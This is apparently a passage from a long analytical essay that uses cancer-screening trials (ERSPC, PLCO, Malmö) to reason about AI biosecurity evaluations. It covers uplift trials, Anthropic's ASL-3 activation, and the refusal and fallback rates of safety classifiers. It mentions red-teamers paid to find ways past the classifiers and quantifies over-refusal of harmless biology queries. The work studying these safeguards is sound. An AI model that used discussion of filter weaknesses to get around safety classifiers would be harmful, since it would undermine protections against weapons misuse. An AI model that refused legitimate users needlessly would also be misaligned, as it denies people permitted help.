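In *Reconsidering the Trade-offs of Prostate Cancer Screening* (2020), Shoag, Nyame and colleagues tried to correct for this before the final data arrived. They assumed that the 20 percent reduction would persist as deaths accumulated, and projected one death prevented for every 385 men and 11 extra diagnoses after 25 years. The trial's actual figures at 23 years were 456 and 12. Their projection was too optimistic about the relative effect, which they had called uncertain, but it was much closer than the 13-year figures then in use. The 23-year estimate is still imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence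 interval (roughly the range of values compatible with the data) of 306 to 943 men.

Results also differed widely between centres. Only the Dutch and Swedish results were statistically significant on their own. In Göteborg, where men were tested every two years, only 217 men had to be invited to prevent one death over 22 years, according to *Variation in harms and benefits of prostate‐specific antigen screening for prostate cancer*. Finland, the largest centre, had a 9 percent reduction that could have been due to chance. The Task Force found no factor that clearly explained the differences.

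### When the control group takes the test too

The American trial is known as PLCO, after the prostate, lung, colorectal and ovarian cancers it covered. *Mortality Results from a Randomized Prostate-Cancer Screening Trial* (Andriole, Crawford and colleagues, 2009) reports the results for 76,693 men assigned to annual PSA tests for six years or to usual care. After seven years, 50 men in the screening group and 44 in the control group had died of prostate cancer.

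Usual care in the United States in the 1990s already included a lot of PSA testing. Andriole and colleagues surveyed a new 1 percent sample of the men every year or two, and estimated that 40 percent of the control group had a routine test in the first year and 52 percent in the sixth. These are yearly rates, so they miss men last tested the year before. Shoag and colleagues reported that nearly 90 percent of the control group had been tested at some point. Shoag noted in an interview for Weill Cornell's *Study Used for Prostate Cancer Screening Guidelines is Flawed, Physicians Say* that the Task Force had quoted 50 percent as the cumulative figure.

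This difference is large enough to change how the trial's result should be interpreted. Suppose screening cuts the risk of dying from prostate cancer by 20 percent. In PLCO's screening group 85 percent of men complied, which would lower the group's deaths from the disease by 17 percent. If half the control group also has tests, its deaths fall by 10 percent, and the gap between the groups narrows to about 8 percent. If 90 percent have tests, the gap disappears. This arithmetic exaggerates the problem because it assumes one test is as effective as six. But the results in the first report were too imprecise to detect even an 8 percent effect, with a confidence interval that ran from 25 percent fewer deaths to 70 percent more.

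PLCO answered a different question from ERSPC. It compared organised yearly testing with the haphazard testing American men were already getting, and found no difference in deaths even after almost 15 years. This result should be useful to a health system considering a formal programme, but it provides very little evidence about whether PSA testing is better than no testing.

The British trial, CAP, had the opposite weakness, because too few men in the screening group were tested. It compared 415,357 men at 573 general practices, some of which sent each man a single invitation for a PSA test, as Martin, Turner and colleagues report in *Prostate-Specific Antigen Screening and 15-Year Prostate Cancer Mortality*. Few men in the control group had tests, but only a third of the invited men had a valid one, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis Using Long‐Term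 Follow‐Up*. CAP showed no effect on prostate cancer deaths after ten years, its planned endpoint. At 15 years, 0.69 percent of the invited men had died of prostate cancer, compared with 0.78 percent of the others, or one death prevented for about every 1,100 invitations.

| Trial | Offer to the screening group | PSA testing in the control group | Prostate cancer deaths in the screening group |
|---|---|---|---|
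| ERSPC | A test every two to four years | Much less than in PLCO | 13% lower at 23 years |
| PLCO | A test every year for six years | Nearly 90% at some point | No significant difference at almost 15 years |
| CAP | One test | 10–15% over ten years | 8% lower at 15 years |

The three trials compared different amounts of PSA testing, so their results don't contradict each other. The benefit was clearest where the two groups differed most in how much testing they received.

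### Fewer metastases but similar deaths

Researchers could save years if they found a surrogate measure, something they could measure early that reliably predicted deaths. For prostate cancer, an obvious candidate is metastasis, the spread of the cancer to other parts of the body, because it usually comes before death from the disease.

A difference in metastases may not lead to a clear difference in deaths, as ProtecT, a British trial of treatments for prostate cancers found by PSA testing, showed. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) followed 1,643 men for a median of 15 years after assigning them to surgery, radiotherapy or active monitoring, in which doctors check the cancer regularly and treat it if it seems to be progressing. Metastases developed in 9.4 percent of the monitored men, compared with 4.7 percent after surgery and 5.0 percent after radiotherapy. This gap had already appeared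 at ten years, and the researchers expected it to lead to more deaths by 15 years. But prostate cancer killed 3.1 percent of the monitored men, 2.2 percent of the surgery group and 2.9 percent of the radiotherapy group, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The trial shows that a halving of metastases is not proof that deaths will halve within 15 years, although anyone who had only the metastasis figures would probably have predicted that surgery halves deaths. Surgery may still lower deaths. Only 45 men in the whole trial had died of prostate cancer, so the data fit anything from a large benefit of surgery to a moderate harm, and 61 percent of the monitored men eventually had surgery or radiotherapy too. Preventing metastatic cancer also has some value even if nobody lives longer, because the disease is painful and needs harsh treatment.

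### How the evidence moved the PSA grade from D to C

In November 2008 PLCO's monitoring board asked for the trial's results to be published before follow-up was complete, because men and their doctors were already making decisions without good information. ERSPC's first report came out at the same time as PLCO's. The Task Force therefore had to judge screening for a slow-developing disease from early results that seemed to disagree.

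In 2012, the US Preventive Services Task Force estimated that PSA screening prevented 0 to 1 prostate cancer deaths per 1,000 men screened, because the ERSPC trial suggested about one and the PLCO trial suggested none. At the time, nearly 90 percent of American men with a cancer found by PSA testing had early treatment. The task force weighed the benefit against harms that came early, were common and often lasted, and gave screening a D grade, meaning it recommended against it.

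Zero was a poor choice for the bottom of that range. It made sense only if PLCO had compared screening with no screening, and even the yearly testing rates in the 2009 paper gave good reason to doubt that. The panel was more careful about time, limiting its claim of a "very small" benefit to the first 10 to 14 years. Readers could easily miss that limit, which mattered a great deal for men in their 50s.

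By 2018 ERSPC had 13 years of follow-up and showed that screening prevented one prostate cancer death per 781 men, or 1.3 per 1,000. The USPSTF's *Screening for Prostate Cancer* adopted the 1.3 figure and estimated that screening also prevented about three cases of metastatic cancer per 1,000. It now described PLCO as a comparison of organised with opportunistic screening. It raised the grade for men aged 55 to 69 to a C.

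The upper end of the estimate had barely moved, from 1 to 1.3 deaths prevented per 1,000 men, but zero benefit was no longer a serious possibility. Treatment was also changing. Shoag and colleagues reported in 2020 that almost half of American men with low-risk prostate cancer were choosing monitoring, which spares many of them the harms of surgery. ERSPC's 23-year result works out to 2.2 deaths prevented per 1,000 men invited, about 70 percent more than the 1.3 used to support the C grade. The panel will have this result for the update now in progress.

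### Mammography before 50

When the Task Force changed its mammography advice in 2009, it judged the benefit by how many women must be screened to save one life, and did not decide that the test worked less well in younger women. The evidence review for that change, Nelson and colleagues' *Final Evidence Summary* (2009), pooled eight trials of women in their 40s and found 15 percent fewer breast cancer deaths among those invited to screening, a result quoted in *Breast cancer screening with mammography in women aged 40–49 years*. The relative benefit seemed about the same for women in their 50s, according to a summary by the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), but breast cancer is less common at 40, so more women that age must be screened to save one life.

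Suppose, using invented death rates, that 3 in 1,000 women in their 40s and 6 in 1,000 in their 50s would die of breast cancer during a trial without screening. If screening reduces deaths by 15 percent in both groups, it prevents 0.45 deaths per 1,000 women in the younger group and 0.9 in the older. Preventing one death would then take about 2,200 invitations in the younger group and 1,100 in the older.

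Shoag and colleagues quote real figures for the older groups from the Task Force's 2016 statement: one death prevented over ten years for every 1,250 women screened at 50 to 59, 476 at 60 to 69 and 769 at 70 to 74. They compare these with ERSPC's 16-year figure, which was then 570 men, and call the benefits similar. The comparison favors the PSA test because its figure covers six more years. At nine years ERSPC's figure was 1,410, slightly worse than mammography for women in their 50s.

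The UK Age trial came closest to the guideline question, comparing screening from age 40 with screening from about 50. Moss, Thomas and colleagues (2005) described its first ten years in *Randomised controlled trial of mammographic screening in women from age 40*. Between 1991 and 1997, 160,921 women joined. A third were invited to annual mammograms from age 40 or 41, and the rest waited for the national programme, which invites women every three years, starting between ages 50 and 52. Around 70 percent of those invited to annual mammograms attended most rounds.

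Neither this trial nor the Canadian one, also designed to study women in their 40s, showed a significant effect on deaths by itself. These deaths are so rare that even 160,000 women can be too few to show an effect. A panel that required one decisive trial would never have recommended mammography at 40. Pooling smaller trials made a recommendation possible, but the panel had to accept a less certain answer.

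### Benchmarks and uplift trials

Nearly everything an AI developer measures before release is a surrogate for the harm it wants to prevent. A benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers, measures what a model can do alone on a computer. But the harm that a biological capability threshold is supposed to prevent also requires a person working with real materials. Uplift trials come closer to measuring that outcome because they include the person.

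Two uplift studies from February 2026 used models of the same generation but reached very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets where a comparison was possible.

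The study had only 57 participants, and ten of them did all the written and multiple-choice work, alternating between working with and without a model. Still, an effect that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The models often did better alone than the novices did using them, so a benchmark score can overstate how much a model helps an untrained user.

#### The 2026 laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them internet access and AI models without safety filters, and the other 76 internet access alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus. The researchers registered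 their plan in advance, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent).

The secondary results slightly favored people with AI models, who had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, though this fell just short of statistical significance. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and their completion rates were higher at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the data. It estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI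 models, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial had only nine successes in total, which is too few to settle much. Reading its main result as "no uplift" would be a mistake, as it was to read PLCO as "no benefit". The researchers had planned for success rates of 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them, and forecasters they surveyed had expected 12 and 27 percent. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

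Comparing this result with the computer-based study is more informative than either result alone. As with metastases and deaths in ProtecT, the effect was large on the surrogate and small or uncertain on the outcome it stands for. The two studies used different people, tasks and scales, so dividing four by 1.4 would not give a valid correction factor. But a developer that relied on benchmarks or written tasks in mid-2025 would probably have overestimated how much its models helped novices with laboratory work.

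That may not be true of current models. The participants mostly used models from the generation of Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, which were more than a year old by December 2026. Newer models arrived only in the last weeks of the trial. Anthropic cited the same problem as one reason the laboratory trial it supported was so inconclusive. ERSPC could run for 23 years because a PSA reading of 4 meant much the same at the end as at the start. Researchers running an uplift trial have to report results within months, or repeat the trial with the same tasks for each new generation of models so that they at least learn the trend.

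### The right control group for an AI threshold

Hong and colleagues compared access to AI models with no access. That comparison can test whether language models in general make novices more dangerous, but a developer deciding on one new release needs to know how much risk that release adds. To measure this, the control group should have the models that are already available. As in PLCO, the control group would then already get much of what the other group gets, so the trial would probably find a small difference. That result would correctly answer the developer's question but would mislead a legislator asking about the whole industry.

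Neither study measured the benefit of a safeguard. A screening trial randomises the policy itself by offering screening to some people and not others, and the difference in deaths is the benefit. An uplift trial randomises access to the model, so it estimates the size of the danger but not how much of it a filter would remove. Zhang and colleagues found that about 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the safeguards. That is discouraging, but the study had no group without safeguards for comparison. A trial with three groups, using the internet alone, a filtered model and an unfiltered one, would measure both the danger and the share of it that the filter removes.

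Outcome trials cannot test some capability thresholds. The novices in the laboratory trial resemble the people in Anthropic's lower threshold for biological weapons, but the higher threshold concerns the work of leading specialists. Researchers could not recruit enough of these specialists for two groups, and the threshold describes a team with far more time and money than any volunteer has in an eight-week trial.

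### Outcomes short of catastrophe

No trial can use a catastrophe as its endpoint. Researchers can't equip attackers at random to see how many succeed, and waiting to count catastrophes would take too long. In the ERSPC prostate screening trial, about 1.5 percent of the men died of prostate cancer, which gave researchers more than 2,000 deaths to compare. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent years without one. Every country also shares the consequences of a widely released model, so no unaffected country could serve as a control group.

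Trials therefore have to stop at an earlier outcome. These are the most practical candidates for misuse:

| Outcome | How to measure it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a safer stand-in for the dangerous task | Uplift trial | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, avoiding detection |
| Steps completed and time taken | The same trial, with more data from each person | Whether partial progress would end in success |
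| Getting restricted help past a filter | Assign testers at random to different filters | Whether the help would have worked |
| Misuse attempts that the developer detects | Introduce a new filter to random groups of users in stages | Undetected attempts, and users who switch to another developer |

The second row would have helped Hong and colleagues most. Almost nobody reached their main outcome because it was so hard, but every participant who started a task contributed to the count of steps. The last row raises an ethical difficulty familiar from medicine. A developer that believes a filter is necessary shouldn't withhold it from half its users, but it can fairly randomise between two filters when it doesn't know which is better.

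Medical researchers come to trust a surrogate measure when trials show that treatments that improve it also reduce deaths. AI researchers can never check a benchmark against a catastrophe in this way, but they can test whether gains on the benchmark predict gains on written tasks, and whether those predict success in a laboratory. For novices using mid-2025 models, gains on written tasks seem to predict laboratory success only weakly.

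## Counting overdiagnosis and needless triggers

Screening trials count diagnoses as well as deaths, and the screened group usually has more diagnoses. Some of the extra diagnoses are cancers found early, which is the purpose of screening, and some are overdiagnosis. The two are so hard to separate that estimates of breast cancer overdiagnosis range from 0 to 54 percent (Ryser, Lange and colleagues, 2022, *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort*). An AI developer trying to measure how often it adds safeguards needlessly has the same problem and much less data.

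### Why nobody can identify a case

A doctor can prove that a tumour was harmless only by leaving it untreated until the patient dies of something else. Doctors treat most of the cancers they find, so they can almost never get this proof.

Better pathology would solve only part of the problem. Some overdiagnosed tumours never progress, and a better test might identify them. Others do progress, but the patient dies of something else, such as a stroke, before the cancer causes symptoms. Pathologists can't distinguish these tumours from dangerous ones under a microscope, because the difference is how long the patient would otherwise have lived.

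Researchers estimate the rate of overdiagnosis in a large group either by counting the surplus of diagnosed cancers that remains long after screening has stopped, or by modelling how long tumours cause no symptoms and calculating how many patients would have died of other causes in that time.

### Counting the surplus

During a screening trial in the Swedish city of Malmö, doctors diagnosed 741 breast cancers in the women invited to screening and 591 in the control group, a difference of 150. If all 150 were early diagnoses, the control group should have caught up after screening stopped. Over the next 11 years, doctors diagnosed 614 more cancers in the control group and 579 in the invited group, which narrowed the gap by only 35. The remaining 115 cancers are the estimate of overdiagnosis. Ending the count when screening stopped would have made that estimate about 30% too high.

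The method needs a control group that is not screened after the trial, because screening would cause overdiagnosis in that group too. *The benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* (Marmot, Altman and colleagues, 2013), an independent panel's report on the British programmes, found only three breast screening trials that met this condition, one in Malmö and two in Canada.

Even with the surplus settled, the percentage depends on what it is a percentage of. The panel worked out four answers from the Malmö data:

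| The surplus as a share of | All women (115 surplus cancers) | Women aged 55–69 (82 surplus cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers in the control group, over the whole follow-up | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| All cancers in the invited group, over the whole follow-up | 8.7% | 10.5% |
| Cancers in the invited group during the screening years | 15.5% | 18.7% |
| Cancers that screening itself found | 24.3% | 29.1% |

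All of these figures are correct. A health minister might want the second row, and a woman who has just had a cancer found by mammogram would want the last. A critic of screening can quote 29 percent and a supporter 9 percent from the same trial, and both will be accurate. The trial's own estimate of 10 percent is also statistically uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1 to 18 percent.

The panel pooled the three trials and estimated that overdiagnosis makes up about 11 percent of the cancers diagnosed in invited women from the start of screening to the end of their lives, and about 19 percent of those diagnosed during the screening years. For 10,000 British women invited for 20 years from age 50, it estimated 681 cancers, of which 129 are overdiagnosed, and 43 deaths prevented. The 129 women are 19 percent of those diagnosed but 1.3 percent of those invited. The panel warned that its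 figures gave "a spurious impression of accuracy", partly because none of the trials had screened women for nearly as long as 20 years.

### Comparing a country with its own past

*Effect of Three Decades of Screening Mammography on Breast-Cancer Incidence* (Bleyer and Welch, 2012) had no control group, so it compared American women aged 40 and over in 1976–1978, before mammography was common, with those in 2006–2008. If screening catches dangerous cancers early, every extra early-stage diagnosis should eventually mean one fewer late-stage diagnosis. Early-stage diagnoses rose by 122 per 100,000 women a year, from 112 to 234, but late-stage diagnoses fell by only 8, from 102 to 94. That left 114 of the 328 yearly diagnoses per 100,000 women in 2006–2008, or about 35 percent, unexplained.

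The calculation assumes that without screening, breast cancer would have been as common in 2008 as in 1976. Bleyer and Welch tested this in women under 40, who rarely have mammograms, and found that the rate of breast cancer had risen by 0.25 percent a year. Assuming the same growth in older women, their main estimate was that 31 percent of breast cancers diagnosed in 2008 were overdiagnosed, affecting more than 70,000 women. Assuming growth of 0.5 percent a year would lower the estimate to 26 percent, and also using the highest late-stage rate on record as the baseline would lower it to 22 percent.

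The large imbalance between 122 and 8 is hard to explain without substantial overdiagnosis. The percentage is much less certain, because nobody could observe how many cancers would have been diagnosed in 2008 without screening. When Marmot and colleagues varied the assumptions behind studies of this type while keeping the data the same, the estimates ranged from 0 to 36 percent of invasive cancers diagnosed during the screening years. They had no reason to prefer one estimate over another, so they set the method aside.

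### Modelling the silent period

Ryser and colleagues did without an unscreened group by estimating how long tumours exist without causing symptoms (the silent period). They used the records of 35,986 American women who had their first mammogram between 2000 and 2018, at ages 50 to 74. If a woman has three clear mammograms and a cancer on the fourth, the tumour either appeared after the third or was there earlier and the test missed it. Cancers that cause symptoms between mammograms also help with the estimate, because they would be rare if silent periods were long. The researchers searched for the combination of silent period, test sensitivity and share of non-progressive tumours that best explained all 718 cancers in the records.

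They estimated that progressive tumours cause no symptoms for 6.6 years on average, and that 4.5 percent of symptomless tumours never progress. They then used life tables to calculate how many women would die of something else first. For women who have a mammogram every two years from age 50 to 74, they estimated that 15.4 percent of screen-detected cancers are overdiagnosed, with a plausible range of 9.4 to 26.5 percent.

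In the model, 11.5 percent of the cancers found at a first mammogram at age 50 are overdiagnosed, and most of these would never progress. At 74 the figure is 23.6 percent, and most of the overdiagnosed tumours would have progressed if the woman had lived long enough. A screening programme's overdiagnosis rate therefore depends heavily on its upper age limit.

The model's main weakness is its estimate of the share of tumours that never progress, which could be anywhere from 0.1 to 14.8 percent. Just over half the women had only one mammogram, and only about 70 of the cancers were found between screens, so the records contain limited information about very slow tumours.

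### Why the breast estimates differ

| Source | Method | Estimate | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot and colleagues | Surplus in three trials | 11% | Cancers from the start of screening to the end of life |
| Marmot and colleagues | The same | 19% | Cancers during the screening years |
| Bleyer and Welch | Surplus over a past period | 31% (22–31%) | All breast cancers in 2008 in women of 40 and over |
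| Ryser and colleagues | Model of the silent period | 15.4% (9.4–26.5%) | Screen-detected cancers |

The panel's 19 percent and Ryser's 15 percent have different denominators, and putting the estimates on one scale widens the disagreement. As a share of screen-detected cancers, which is Ryser's measure, the Malmö result for women aged 55 to 69 is 29 percent, nearly twice Ryser's figure. The 31 percent from Bleyer and Welch would also rise on that measure, because their denominator includes cancers that women found themselves. Ryser and colleagues argue that surplus counts are usually too high because studies rarely meet the conditions for a fair comparison. That criticism applies much more strongly to Bleyer and Welch than to a randomised trial like Malmö, though Malmö's confidence interval is wide enough to be compatible with Ryser's figure.

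The USPSTF's 2024 statement gives overdiagnosis estimates from both methods without choosing between them. The trial estimates range from 11 to 19 percent. The simulations estimate 14 overdiagnosed women per 1,000 screened from age 40 to 74, with individual models ranging from 4 to 37.

The ratio of overdiagnosed women to deaths prevented doesn't depend on which cancers are used as the denominator, but it varies even more between estimates because it combines two uncertain numbers. The British panel's figures give a ratio of 3. A later cohort study, *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening*, estimates 1.25 and cites a European working group whose figures give about 0.5.

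### Prostate cancer and the harms of treatment

The USPSTF estimated in 2018 that 20 to 50 percent of cancers found by PSA testing are overdiagnosed. The high figure is plausible because many older men have prostate cancer without knowing it. Autopsies of men who died of other causes found it in more than 20 percent of those in their 50s and more than a third of those in their 70s. A test that leads to enough biopsies will find many of these tumours. Even after 23 years of follow-up, the European trial had 12 extra diagnoses for each death prevented, four times the British panel's ratio for breast cancer.

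The physical harms begin with the biopsy, which can cause pain, bleeding and infection and sends about 1 man in 100 to hospital. Treatment does far more harm. If 100 men with overdiagnosed cancers had their prostates removed, then at the Task Force's rates about 20 would need pads for long-term incontinence, 67 would have long-term erectile dysfunction and 5 would have serious surgical complications. About 3 in 1,000 men die during or soon after the operation. Radiotherapy leaves more than half of men with erectile dysfunction and up to 1 in 6 with lasting bowel problems.

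An overdiagnosed breast cancer can lead to surgery, radiotherapy and years of medication. Many more women have a false positive, which can cause anxiety and further tests. Over ten years of mammograms every two years, about 1 in 15 women will have a biopsy because of a false positive. Researchers can count biopsies and ask men about incontinence after prostate cancer treatment, but it's much harder to say how many weeks of worry are as bad as either.

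The harm of overdiagnosis depends on both how often it happens and what doctors do next. Among American men with low-risk prostate cancer, the share choosing monitoring over immediate treatment rose from about 10 percent in 2005–2009 to 40 percent in 2010–2013. This shift reduced the harm of overdiagnosis without changing its rate, though monitoring required repeated tests and biopsies.

### What a needless trigger costs

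A trigger can be needless because the model never had the dangerous ability, or because a newer model replaced it before anyone used it to cause severe harm. Developers have measured two of the costs that follow:

| Cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Legitimate users refused, or moved to a weaker model | Measured by the developer, mostly as a share of all traffic |
| Extra computing | Measured by the developer |
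| Benefits delayed | Asserted |
| Lead lost to less careful developers | Asserted |
| Safety staff diverted from other work | Asserted |

The unmeasured losses could well be larger, especially if the trigger leads to a pause. Measuring delayed benefits would require knowing what people would have done with the model during the delay. How much of its lead a company loses depends on whether competitors speed up, slow down or take no notice. For staff time, a company can count the people working on a filter or on security, but it can't tell from a headcount what safety research they would otherwise have done, or whether that research would have been more useful.

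### The ASL-3 activation of May 2025

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 is the best-documented case of a developer adding safeguards without knowing whether a model needed them. The safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, guarded against misuse and theft. Anthropic's policy at the time required them at a threshold close to the lower of today's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

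Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company made the decision in stages. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was well below the threshold but had improved on tasks that stand in for parts of weapons development. After releasing it, Anthropic decided to apply the protections to its next top model even if testing had not shown a need for them. It wanted to be ready before the protections became necessary and expected to need practice in getting them right.

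The evidence on Opus 4 then raised the company's suspicion without confirming it:

- Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, including tasks about acquiring viruses.
- Its behaviour was more concerning in sessions where experts tried to draw out dangerous help, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.
- It was better at using tools and at carrying out long sequences of work.

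Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. It was still investigating whether the protections were necessary when it released Opus 4, and reserved the right to remove them if they were not. According to Anthropic's system card, it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the lower ASL-2 standard at the same time because that model's improvements were more modest. So the decision distinguished between models. But every item on the list is a surrogate, and the activation report describes the differences in words, so a reader can't tell how far Opus 4 was from the threshold.

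The protections included classifiers that checked users' requests and the model's answers and blocked harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways past the classifiers, limited how fast data could leave its systems, and required two people to authorise certain actions. It expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests and add "only moderate" computing costs. Vetted organisations could get exemptions, which limits the harm of a needless trigger in roughly the way monitoring limits the harm of overdiagnosis.

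#### Was it needless?

The closest thing to a follow-up test is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models of about the same generation as Opus 4. It did not show a clear advantage for novices with AI, which is some evidence that Opus 4 did not need ASL-3. This evidence is weak because the trial had so few successes and the threshold also covers groups working for longer than eight weeks.

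A third possibility is that the trigger was early. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in Anthropic's tests a later model, Claude Fable 5, could give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift". If those tests are right, the company eventually needed strong filters, and by then it had a year of experience with them. The 35 cancers by which Malmö's control group caught up are a fair comparison, because at the time they looked the same as the 115 and only years of follow-up distinguished them. Current evidence suggests that the activation was probably early for Anthropic as a company, whether or not Opus 4 itself needed it.

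### Refusal rates and computing costs

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's filters now add much less computation than the first version did. The original research system increased computation by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. A newer system runs a check that uses very little computation on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one, adding about 1 percent to computation overall. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries, which Anthropic calls an 87 percent drop.

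The drop in the amount of computing needed is large and credible. The drop in refusals is less certain because the original rise was small enough that it could have been due to chance, as Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges. It is also unclear how many of the refused queries were harmless. The technical paper on the newer system, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, gives the same 0.05 percent as a refusal rate on production traffic, which would include any correct refusals.

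The choice of denominator is again the bigger difficulty. Out of 100,000 harmless queries, a rate of 0.05 percent means 50 refusals. Most people never ask about pathogens, so those 50 will be concentrated among the few who do. If biologists sent 200 of the queries and received all 50 refusals, the filter refused a quarter of their queries. Dividing refusals by all traffic is like dividing the number of overdiagnosed women by the number invited to screening, which reduced the overdiagnosis figure from 19 percent to 1.3 percent.

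Fable 5 provided a real example in June 2026. When its filters flag a request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 5, an older and weaker model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The company's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). Yet Constantin reports that at launch Anthropic was diverting almost all biology queries and had knowingly accepted a large number of false positives. The low average therefore didn't reflect the experience of people with biology questions, such as a doctor who wanted help with a lab result. Some users' sessions also stopped in the middle of a task.

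A fallback is a milder harm than a refusal, since the user still gets an answer. The loss is how much worse the fallback model's answer is, which could be nothing for a school biology question and a lot for a difficult research problem. Anthropic could measure it by giving both models the same sample of harmless flagged questions and having experts compare the answers.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its filters block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its testing, mainly by letting through everyday health and educational questions. Work with both peaceful and military uses, such as virology and toxicology, stayed restricted. The figure implies that, by Anthropic's own later judgement, roughly 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks under the old rules were unnecessary, and some of the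 remaining 15 may have been too.

That estimate was possible only because the fallbacks were visible and users complained. Fable 5 also had safeguards against helping people develop rival frontier models, and at first users could not see when they were active. Anthropic made them visible after criticism and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", while warning that false positives might increase for a time. Users can't report a weakened answer if they don't know a filter weakened it, so a hidden safeguard will seem to do less harm than it does.

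### The records outsiders would need

Expert reviewers can recognise a wrongly blocked question about blood tests by reading it. But this false positive of the filter doesn't show whether the model needed a filter. That depends on what attackers would have done with an unprotected model.

Even a close look at the people involved may not show whether a trigger was needless. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) notes that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate. The visible result is a closed account whether Anthropic interrupted useful science or stopped work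 that might have led to something terrible.

Outsiders could still estimate rates, as cancer researchers do, if developers published the right records. The most useful would be these:

- A random sample of blocked requests, judged by independent experts who don't know what the filter decided about each one, with harmless requests that passed mixed in. Anthropic already monitors its false positives, so much of the raw material exists.
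- Refusal and fallback rates for biologists, doctors and security researchers separately, as well as for all users.
- A log of every threshold decision, including those that went the other way, with the test results behind it and the date of any later test that confirmed or refuted the ability.
- The date when models without comparable safeguards reached the same ability, since a filter on one model prevents little once attackers can use another.
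- The number of apparent misuse attempts on similar models with and without the safeguard.

The log and the dates would support something like Ryser's method, because they show how long a suspected ability stays unconfirmed and how often a newer model arrives before it is confirmed. The misuse counts would support a surplus count like Malmö's. Sonnet 4, released without the ASL-3 filters, is a poor control group for Opus 4 because Anthropic had judged it less capable. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors is more promising, because researchers could compare the number of dangerous requests in those unfiltered chats with the number in filtered ones. The contractors would be the closest thing yet to an unscreened population, though people doing paid work are much less likely than the public to include an attacker.

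Even with perfect records, small numbers would make the rate of needless triggers hard to estimate. If developers had triggered safeguards ten times and later evidence showed that three of those triggers were needless, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7 to 65 percent. To narrow it much, developers would have to pool their decisions for years and agree in advance on what counts as needless.

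## Comparing options with simulation models

A trial measures what one screening schedule did, but a panel has to choose among dozens, most of which nobody has tested. Since 2009, the Task Force has relied on computer models that simulate women's lives under each mammography schedule. The models supply estimates that no trial could, but critics of the 2024 change accused the panel of relying on them too heavily.

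### Questions the trials left open

The UK Age trial was large, but it compared only two starting ages and could not show a clear effect on deaths. Researchers have studied screening intervals even less. The USPSTF's 2024 statement reports no randomised trial that directly compared the effects of annual and biennial (every two years) mammograms on deaths. Two trials from the 1980s and 1990s compared annual screening with screening every three years and found no difference in deaths or tumour features.

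Most of the trials also date from the 1970s and 1980s, as Jørgensen, a Danish professor who studies screening, points out in an essay for the newsletter Sensible Medicine. Since then, drugs such as tamoxifen have become standard, and the risk of dying from breast cancer has halved for women under 50. Better treatment can shrink the benefit of screening because it saves some women whose cancers are found late. Many clinics have also switched to 3D mammography, which combines several X-ray views, and no trial has measured its effect on deaths.

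New trials are unlikely to fill these gaps. Mandelblatt, Cronin and colleagues (2009) judged that further trials of screening ages and intervals were not feasible, so they used simulation models in *Effects of Mammography Screening Under Different Screening Schedules*.

### How a breast cancer model works

The Cancer Intervention and Surveillance Modeling Network (CISNET) is a group of research teams funded by the US National Cancer Institute. Six of its teams have built breast cancer models. The details differ, but the sequence is broadly this:

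1. The model creates a woman and draws an age at which she will die of something other than breast cancer, using national death rates.
2. It draws whether and when she develops a tumour, using estimated cancer rates for a population without screening. It also draws the tumour's type and how long it will stay silent.
3. It applies the screening schedule. A mammogram during the silent period finds the tumour with a probability that depends on her age, the density of her breasts and the time since her last mammogram. If no mammogram finds it, symptoms eventually do.
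4. It assigns treatment according to the tumour's type and stage, and works out when the cancer would kill her, if at all.
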